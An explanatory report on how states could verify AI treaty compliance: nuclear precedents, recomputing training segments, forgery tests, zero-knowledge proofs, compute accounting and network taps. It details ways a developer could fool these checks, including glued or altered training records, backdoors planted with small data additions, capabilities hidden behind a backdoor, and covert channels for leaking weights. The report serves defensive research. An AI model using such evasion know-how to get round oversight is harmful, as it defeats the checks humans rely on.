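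Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned 30 days later, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Iran* (2025). Iran, China and Russia have since declared that the underlying UN resolution expired on October 18, 2025, according to Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231*, so even these automatic sanctions are in dispute.

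Snapback restored the sanctions in a month, but not the inspectors' access. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that by mid-November 2026 Iran had not let them return to the bombed sites. The IAEA said that month that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. States planning reversible limits on AI would need to decide how to keep monitoring in place after any party withdraws, including the one that demanded the limits.

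### Testing before agreement

Negotiators on nuclear testing had to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts the dispute over on-site inspections in early 1963, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors had to visit suspicious sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

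Scientists from several countries then worked on the problem without waiting for the politicians. Their Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and jointly testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's network of about 300 monitoring stations detects sound waves, seismic waves and airborne particles from explosions. According to Baker, it detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

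The treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The sensors run anyway, but nobody can carry out the treaty's on-site inspections, the issue the two sides could not agree on in 1963. The group's work is good evidence that states can build and test a verification system before they agree on a ban, but weaker evidence that a working system leads to a ban.

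Daley thinks AI would need much faster testing than this, in short cycles that might begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. The scientists also had an established arms-control process. The United States and China have less of a process to build on, since China has consistently rejected three-way talks with Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals. In November 2026 the three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

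The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but still has no standing verification system. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking which one it is making may see valuable trade secrets. Talks on adding inspections failed amid disputes over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls. A state that joins an AI pause on the understanding that inspections will come later could likewise wait decades for them.

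### What comparisons across treaties suggest for AI

Baker draws a cautiously hopeful conclusion from this history. The strongest verification systems for nonproliferation, US–Russian arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures, although few states are known to have tested them by cheating. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the problems in verifying rules on very large training runs would mostly be ones that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Baker considers only training on large numbers of specialized chips, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips could help verify how their owners use them.

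Baker calls for researchers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and for states to set up an initial, incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly when political support appeared. The second recommendation is similar to the case for starting with training-run reports.

The nuclear record fits this idea. IAEA inspections began with research reactors, grew to cover all declared nuclear facilities and later extended to undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites alone, then added inspections of intermediate-range missiles and later of long-range ones. But this sequence does not prove that the early steps caused the later ones. The IAEA gained its broadest powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and START I, which extended inspections to long-range missiles, was signed as the Soviet Union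 was falling apart. The early steps may only have let governments act faster once they wanted broader inspections. Baker's study covers only verification, not the other reasons negotiations might fail.

Cost is a less serious objection. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022. MIRI's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, so that budget would buy roughly a quarter of the chips in a 20,000-chip cluster.

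The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms, such as inspections, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Using this database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an international institution in 47.4% of cases, and these inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. For a broad AI treaty, the researchers therefore propose a new inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and visit sites when something looked wrong.

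These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how often inspectors caught violations, so they cannot show that one arrangement works better than another.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines factors including the number of checks, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically.

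| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Wan and colleagues chose the weights during a two-day research event, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. Treaties on more dangerous weapons tend to score higher, and Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar power and similar reasons to demand strict checks of each other. A government that believes it is well ahead in AI may not see its rival as an equal.

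### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied any number of times. A state could show inspectors that it had deleted ten declared copies and still keep the whole capability on a hidden drive. Production records could reveal that a developer trained the model, but comparing inputs and outputs would not show how many copies it made.

Copying also makes the timing of inspections more important. Daley observes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model can report it but are too late to give warning. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. At least one quarterly visit would fall during the 145-day training run in the earlier example, but the same run on 100,000 chips would take 29 days and could start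 and finish between two visits.

Chips also have far more lawful uses than most things arms inspectors look for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Uranium enrichment also has both civilian and military uses, but centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium release distinctive particles that inspectors can collect. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors would have to examine the computation itself, which requires experts whom AI companies also want to hire. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

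AI models can also help build their successors, which warheads cannot do. Amodei's case for a slower pace rests partly on evidence that this has begun. A state that secretly trains a better model can use it to develop the next one sooner, so its advantage may keep growing while diplomats argue about the evidence. Inspection methods would also become outdated quickly. The chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

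This prospect affects whether states are willing to agree at all. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it and that a few more missiles would not change that. Daley warns that a state expecting a lasting advantage from winning the AI race would have no comparable reason for restraint, and might refuse to give its rival even advance notice of a training run.

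## How can a verifier check that a declared training run happened as reported?

The best-developed method is to repeat small parts of the run and compare the results with the developer's records. Training is a sequence of steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of data. Anyone who has the code, the batch and the weights from before a step can compute the weights that should follow, so the verifier can check one part of a run without repeating everything before it.

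### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how rival states could use this method (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). The Prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the data in the order used, and snapshots of the weights. A check would go like this:

1. Before training, the Prover fixes the code, the settings, the random seed and the order of the data, and gives the Verifier a hash of them, so it can't swap in different ones later.
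2. During training, the Prover saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and files a hash of each. A snapshot also includes the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight.
3. Once the Prover has filed the hashes, the Verifier picks some segments, meaning stretches of training between two neighboring snapshots.
4. The Prover brings the files for those segments to a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
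5. The cluster loads the first snapshot of a segment, trains on the recorded data, and compares the weights it reaches with the second snapshot. Only the verdict leaves the room.

Repeating the whole run would be more thorough than a partial check, but it would cost as much as the original training. Scher and Thiergart note that a partial check still lets the Verifier confirm practically every property of a run, including the model's architecture and data, because the Prover has to hand over the full transcript for the trusted cluster to work from.

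A verified transcript also allows a better estimate of a run's size than counting chips does, because the estimate can be calculated from the number of weights and tokens, without knowing how heavily the chips were used. The estimate still omits computation that isn't recorded in the transcript, such as generating synthetic samples that the developer then discarded.

The method adapts "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers then found ways to forge the records with less computation than honest training takes. Broadly, the scheme gave forgers too much freedom to choose convenient starting weights and to craft or reorder the data so that the record led to the model they wanted.

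Checks on states would need to be stronger still. A thief claiming someone else's model has little reason to spend more than training one would cost, but a state hiding a forbidden run might pay double, and it can work from that run's genuine records. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program, which would also stop a Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from scratch. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, since the Prover has to file its hashes before it knows what the tests will be.

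### The first experiments

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a version of this scheme in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 snapshots. They also analyzed published snapshots of three Pythia models, the largest with a billion weights.

Their main new tool uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For any passage, they calculated:

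memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The score tends to peak in the first snapshot after the model trains on the passage and then decline. If a developer claims to have used certain data in a segment but the score does not rise there, the developer probably did not train on that data. Calculating the score requires only running the model, which takes much less compute than training it, so the Verifier can test every segment.

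The researchers then simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | What the forger does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins snapshots from two different runs, hiding how the second one began | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Fills in the jump with averages of the two snapshots | No rise in memorization at the invented snapshots |
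| Added data | Also trains on data it has not declared | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining the segment |
| Omitted data | Skips some of the declared data | Low memorization for part of the data |

The tests detected all four. A 1% sample of the training text was enough to distinguish honest segments from ones in which the forger had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The memorization test can't detect added data, because the Verifier doesn't know which passages to try, but retraining did detect it, even when the forger had added only 5% computer code to a single segment. With 1% samples, the new tests added 1.3% to the training computation, not counting any retraining.

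To stop forgers from crafting their data, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a completely different order, so a forger can't know in advance what the weights will be when the model trains on a given batch.

The paper lists several attacks that its tests would miss. A developer could add a little data to a few segments, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. It could also edit the weights slightly by hand. The method for fixing the data order requires knowing the data in advance, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which the model practices on tasks and learns from its own attempts. The GPT-2 run was also tiny, at about 6.5 ×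 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 15 million times larger.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *s* of the segments is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, the Verifier has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one in 300 checks. If it finds nothing wrong in *n* checks, it can be 95% confident that the false share is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% after 300 checks and 0.03% after 10,000. The total number of segments hardly matters, so a run ten times as long doesn't need ten times as many checks.

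Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared this formula with experiments on networks of up to 500,000 weights. Their simulated forger trained honestly for part of a run and invented the rest, and the Verifier checked ten segments. When the forger invented 10% of the run, the formula predicts that about 35% of forgeries will pass, and 31–49% did. When it invented 30%, the formula predicts 3%, and 2–4% passed. When it invented half the run, no forgery passed.

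Detection in these tests depended almost entirely on recomputation. Programs that used only statistics the developer reported during training did barely better than chance when the forger copied those statistics from a genuine stretch of the run.

The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the Verifier will choose. This is hard to ensure because the developer also wants to delete old snapshots to save space. In SciCheck, the developer files hashes for one pass through the data, learns which of those segments the Verifier will check, and deletes the snapshots it no longer needs. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the developer knows there will be ten checks in total, it can cheat safely once the tenth has been drawn. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer can't use earlier draws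 to predict later ones.

The segments also have to form a single chain. Otherwise a developer could submit genuine segments from a harmless run along with the final weights of a different one. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme that prevents this by using each snapshot as both the end of one segment and the start of the next, from the declared starting weights to the delivered model.

Even then, random checks are poor at finding a violation confined to a few segments. With a snapshot every hour, the 145-day run on 20,000 chips from the earlier example has 3,480 segments. If just one is false, 300 random checks have only an 8.6% chance of including it. One false segment may hide months of undeclared training, as in a gluing forgery, where only the join is false. The Verifier therefore also needs to measure how far the weights moved in every segment and retrain any segments that stand out. A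 backdoor is harder to find this way because a few pieces of data may be enough to plant one without causing a visible jump in the weights.

Repeating 300 one-hour segments to check a run would take 8.6% of the original computation, or 250 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. Saving snapshots every ten minutes would shorten the segments and reduce the time to about 42 days, but it would produce 20,880 snapshots. For a model with a trillion weights, these would fill about 42 petabytes even without the training algorithm's running averages. Choi and colleagues suggest using less hardware by having the Prover retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save snapshots much closer together. The Verifier would then check a few of the short stretches between them.

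### Why identical runs give different results

These checks require deciding when two sets of weights match, but honest repetitions of a training run often differ slightly. Chips round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. If a chip adds 65,504 and −65,504 and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different chips add in different orders. In another of the paper's examples, Nvidia's L40S chip gives 0 for a short sum and its A100 gives 0.002. These differences accumulate over thousands of training steps.

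The Verifier can allow for this by accepting any result that is close enough, but a forged result can then pass if its error is within the tolerance. In the SciCheck experiments, the tolerance for image-recognition networks was sometimes as high as 84% of the distance the weights had moved in the segment. One forgery passed because the Verifier checked the segment where the forger had stopped training partway through, and the error was within the tolerance.

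The alternative is to make the results match exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this for a complete pre-training run of a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Their software fixes the order of every addition, the order of the data, and the way chips combine their results. Anyone can replay a step of the run on different hardware, including an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop, and should get the same result down to the last bit. Since no single machine could replay the whole run, the developers propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until they have covered all of them. Full coverage would leave no unchecked step in which a backdoor could have been planted.

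Training for exact matching took about five times as much computing as it would have with ordinary optimized software. The run used only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be roughly 25,000 times larger. The library that makes the operations reproducible is proprietary, which could be a problem for a state that wants to inspect every part of the system.

Much of that overhead comes from making different kinds of hardware produce identical results, so it is lower if the Verifier uses the same kind of chips as the Prover. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown may be greater for larger models, because developers often split each layer across several chips, and the existing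 repeatable method for combining those chips' results reduces the bandwidth between them by 64–89%.

For inference, exact matching may not require any slowdown. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference software usually gives identical results under the same conditions. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. The main exception was software that lets parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finish.

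Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced the chips' results exactly, including 71 million intermediate values in one test. A Verifier could use such a program without owning the Prover's chips or trusting their manufacturer. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training and inference. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead presents new inference software that makes a major part of the model's calculations come out the same on three generations of Nvidia chips.

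Cankaya did not test training, where software more often adds results in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and according to Cankaya the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses them because they make training more stable. Progress on inference would also help with reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit to the random seeds the model uses to produce its practice attempts. The verifier could then regenerate those attempts and confirm that the model learned from them.

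Exact matching can fail honest training segments because chips sometimes make mistakes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A ten-minute segment on 20,000 chips takes about 3,300 chip-hours. If every error altered the weights, between 10 and 85 of 300 honest segments would fail an exact comparison. The Verifier would need a way to distinguish these errors from tampering, and a cheater would try to make its changes look like chip errors.

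### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets its reader check that someone carried out a computation correctly, without seeing the secret inputs. For example, a developer could prove that a model whose weights match a certain hash produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights. For a training run, the developer would prove that the committed code and data turned one set of weights into another. The verifier wouldn't need to see the data or repeat the computation. However, the proof would cover only that computation, so it would not rule out a second run on other chips.

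The difficulty is that proofs are slow to produce. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can prove inference at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer small model from Google. The paper reports that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, and checking a proof takes only a few seconds. But at 174 tokens a minute, proving GPT-2's inference on the 8.8 billion tokens in the experiment by Choi and colleagues would take 96 years, and inference is only part of the computation in training.

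Few systems can prove any training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe one that takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. These methods also convert the model's numbers to a different kind of arithmetic, so they don't prove exactly what the chips did.

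In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed checking samples of a training run's calculations instead of proving the whole run. The developer would commit to the code, data and starting weights, then file hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables would independently record what the machines sent each other. The auditor would pick a step, and the developer would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen numbers from the calculation were correct. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is at most about 10⁻²⁰.

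The design could also enforce a compute threshold. Each proof would add the step's FLOP to a running total and show that the total was still below a limit the developer declared at the start. A state could then show that a run stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model's architecture.

The researchers estimate that a working prototype would take about three years, until mid-2029, and would add 2–10% to the cost of training. This estimate is ambitious, since they have not yet measured the full system's performance. They list 13 unsolved problems, the riskiest being the calculation of how each weight should change. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this calculation for a full language model using the arithmetic that chips use, and the researchers say that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning,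 training across several data centers, and models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the most advanced models now do.

Recomputation in a trusted cluster therefore looks closer to usable, although it isn't ready either. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open challenge, along with detecting code and data that a developer designed to fool partial recomputation.

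### Testing what the declared model can do

A state may care more about what a rival's model can do than about how it was trained. An agreement might, for instance, forbid wide release of a model until tests show that it gives little help to people trying to build biological weapons. Subgoal 1.B is to check that a declared model has the required properties. The Prover doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the Verifier doesn't want to reveal its test questions, because the Prover could train the model to answer them badly.

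Shavit's trusted cluster could avoid this problem. It would take the weights from the Prover and the questions from the Verifier, run the test, and release only the score.

The Prover might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. To prevent this, the cluster can hash the submitted weights and compare the result with the hash of the final snapshot from the verified training run. Any later fine-tuning changes the hash and would require a new test. Quantization would too, unless the Verifier repeats it in the cluster and gets the same file.

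The Verifier also has to know that the model it tested is the one in service, which it can check by sampling real answers and recomputing them with the tested weights. Badash and colleagues give the example of a company that secretly serves a smaller model to save money, and the same check would reveal a more capable one. If 0.1% of answers came from a different model, checking 3,200 answers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, according to Cankaya. For a model with 100 billion active weights and conversations of typical length, recomputing those answers would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under three hours on a single H100 at 40% utilization. The Verifier would need a record of questions and answers that the Prover can't edit, perhaps from a network tap. Similar checks could help to show that a company no longer serves a model it has retired.

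Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a shared room, and are much closer to practical for tests than for training. At the top speed reported by Gailly and colleagues, proving GPT-2's answers to 1,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about nine hours. The Prover would see the questions because it would run the model. That does no harm if the Prover has already committed to the weights, but the Verifier would need new questions for the next model.

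The hardest case is a model that has a dangerous ability but doesn't show it. Choi and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers, for example with a backdoor that unlocks them. Checking hashes would not reveal this, because the tested weights really are the ones in use. One response, which Shavit's proposal allows for, is to briefly train the model on the dangerous task inside the trusted cluster and see how quickly it improves. The Verifier should also let the model work for as long as a determined user would. If each attempt took 10 million tokens, 1,000 attempts by the same model would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about an hour and a half at 40% utilization, though chips generating text often run well below that.

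## How can a verifier know that declared data centers ran nothing else?

Recomputing a declared training run can confirm that it happened as reported, but the same chips may have done other work. To check for a forbidden run, a verifier can calculate how much computation the chips could have done, subtract the work it has verified, and see whether the remainder would be enough for such a run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

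### A month's account

The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples has 14.4 million chip-hours to spend in 30 days. An invented account for one month might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 14,400,000 |
| Verified inference | 9,000,000 |
| Verified training | 4,300,000 |
| Verified repairs and idle time | 800,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

At 40% utilization, a chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the unexplained 2.1% of chip time could hide about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but an operator who spread a run over three such months could reach 1.3 × 10²⁴. To keep a full year's unexplained total below the limit, the Verifier would have to account for all but 0.4% of the chips' time. At a site with 100,000 chips, it could leave only 0.08% unexplained. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, almost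 40% of the smaller cluster's time could go unexplained for a year. Compute accounting is therefore much better for ruling out the largest runs than for enforcing a low limit.

The allowance has to cover all of a state's data centers together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the working assumption that developers will be able to split a large run among several data centers with little loss of efficiency. If ten sites each had their own allowance of just under 10²⁴ FLOP, a state could combine the allowances into a run almost ten times the limit.

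Counting chip-hours also doesn't measure how much of the chips' capacity was used. Suppose a developer declares a training run that kept the whole cluster busy for 30 days, and the Verifier confirms that it took 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 30% utilization. If good engineers could have run the same job at 40%, it needed only 22.5 days, and the chips could have done another 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining time. The Verifier therefore needs a reliable estimate of how fast a declared job should run on given hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also suggest measuring power, because chips that draw more than the declared job needs may be doing something else too.

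These estimates will always have some error. Baker and colleagues therefore think checks from outside the chips would work best early in an agreement, before better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same unexplained share.

### From the server to the verdict

An account like this is only as reliable as the evidence for each entry. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to collect that evidence in existing data centers. MIRI published the paper in June 2026 as a working draft, with questions for outside experts throughout.

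The design starts from a group of servers that can exchange data with the outside world only through cables the inspectors have tapped. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. A single question to a chatbot would go through the system like this:

1. The question enters the group of servers, and the model's answer leaves on the same cable. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, without working out where one file ends and the next begins.
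2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic, signs it, and sends it to the Verifier over an optical fiber. The Prover gets a copy of the hashes and compares them with its own record of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The Prover stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest, which is a list of the files that each set of hashes covers.
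4. At any later time, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room in the Prover's data center.
5. The Prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work exactly.
6. The room contains at least three small clusters. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another, and a third party the last. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, then runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
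7. Each cluster checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether it was inference or training and whether the model was on an approved list. If the clusters agree, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might list only the hashes they checked.

If the Prover cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate that too. A dishonest Verifier could make its own cluster fail on purpose, and each failure would give it one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many failures to accept.

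Cankaya does not say what an investigation would involve, since that is partly a political question, but the details matter in practice. If the Verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if the parties routinely excused faults, a cheater could pass off a violation as a fault.

The system also needs the Prover to explain nearly all the traffic that leaves its servers. Much of that traffic, such as logins, file transfers and messages that manage the machines, has nothing to do with running models. Cankaya asks engineers how much of it an operator could realistically make reproducible.

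### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

It would be simpler to build one inspection chip that both states trust, but nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. The change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

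In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own machines and uses them to check the other side's. The only parts both sides must inspect and trust are simple physical ones, such as optical splitters. A basic splitter is made of glass fibers fused together so that light from one continues into two. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and it has no software to corrupt.

Splitters let each side watch the other without being able to interfere. The Verifier's tap could hide a message in the timing or color of its light pulses, so the Prover passes the hashes through its own gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back. That gateway could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends the Verifier a copy of its output.

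The clusters in the sealed room need fast AI chips, which are too complicated to vet fully. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple computer. It sends the AI chips the inputs but withholds the recorded answer and compares the results itself, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

Random checks also give the Verifier one advantage, because a state that wants to cheat and stay in the agreement has to escape detection every time. But the state can practice on a copy of the equipment before it tries to cheat.

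All of this depends on guards, cameras and sensors to stop anyone from adding a cable or radio that bypasses the tap. Cankaya thinks hidden signals can realistically be held below about a kilobit a second, but not eliminated. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because even a few leaked bits could reveal something important about the Prover's data.

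### What researchers have built so far

Two months before that paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) described the tap in more detail. The device would sit where a data center's network connects to the outside world. Besides computing hashes, it would make it harder to hide messages in the traffic. Some of the numbers in each packet's addressing information are arbitrary, so an operator could use them to encode a message. The device would replace them with random numbers that neither side controls, produced by combining a number from each side. Each side would commit to its number before seeing the other's. The device would also release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.

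Nobody has built this device. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They argue existing hardware can close the gap. Other engineers have already built machines that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of fast taps to record trading. The researchers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

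They also estimated how much data the Prover would have to keep. A site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year if it sent each token in its own message, as chatbots often do when they stream an answer. Hard drives to store all of it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Sending several tokens together and compressing the records would considerably reduce the amount of data.

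The biggest remaining leak is in the answers. If the Verifier accepts answers that recomputation reproduces only approximately, the small differences could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 40 megabits a second in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity. That is enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Exact recomputation could close the leak, which is one reason Cankaya's work on reproducing chips' rounding matters.

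The chips could still do hidden work even if a perfect tap stopped the results from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues reason that, after enough successful checks, the Verifier could conclude that the chips had no time left for anything else. That conclusion requires the kind of account described above, but their paper only outlines how to draw one up and leaves the details to other researchers' forthcoming work.

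### Other ways to check what the chips are doing

Network taps compete with several other methods, which differ in how ready they are and how easily a data center could add them.

| Method | State of development | Adding it to existing data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps and recomputation | A design and a software simulation; many of the parts are on sale | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1%, within weeks or months |
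| On-chip reporting | Some chips have the basic features, but with security flaws | Owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposals | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned connections |
| Bandwidth limits | A proposal that uses ordinary network equipment | New network settings or wiring, and inspections for extra cables |
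| Workload classification | Demonstrations; not yet reliable | Power meters or existing measurements, perhaps one set per server rack |

In on-chip reporting, the AI chip produces signed records of its own work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. That software could issue a certificate for each result, stating which code and data produced it. The operator can't leave a job out of the record if it can't turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues think on-chip reporting would show more about a chip's work than any outside device could.

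Some of the technology exists. The H100 and several other chips offer confidential computing, which protects data even from the owner of the machine processing it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test AI models confidentially. But these features were not designed to withstand a hostile government that owns the chip. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

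Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move the security features off the AI chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip or server, and a separate device inside checks the data that passes in and out. The device could also block forbidden work. Because the Verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip, the method could work with older hardware. But to record all data sent between chips, engineers would have to redesign connections that manufacturers keep secret or build into the same package as the chip.

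Bandwidth limits would slow large training runs much more than inference, because training needs much more communication. Groups of chips that train a model together must regularly combine their changes to the weights, which for a model with a trillion weights means sending about 2 terabytes each time. A group of 256 chips running inference at 2,000 tokens a second per chip sends out only about 100 megabytes a second, even if each token is sent in its own packet. If the parties limited each group to 1 gigabyte a second, ten times that rate, one exchange of weight changes would take about 33 minutes, and a training run with 10,000 exchanges would spend 231 days on them.

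The limit becomes much weaker if developers learn to train with fewer exchanges. With one exchange for every 100 steps, the same run would need only 2.3 days of communication. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart suggesting that inference needs very little outside bandwidth, but that efficient training over slow connections may also be possible. A group of 256 H100s could train a model with no outside connection, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about 113 days at 40% utilization. Parties that relied on bandwidth limits would therefore need to keep the groups small or check what each one had done.

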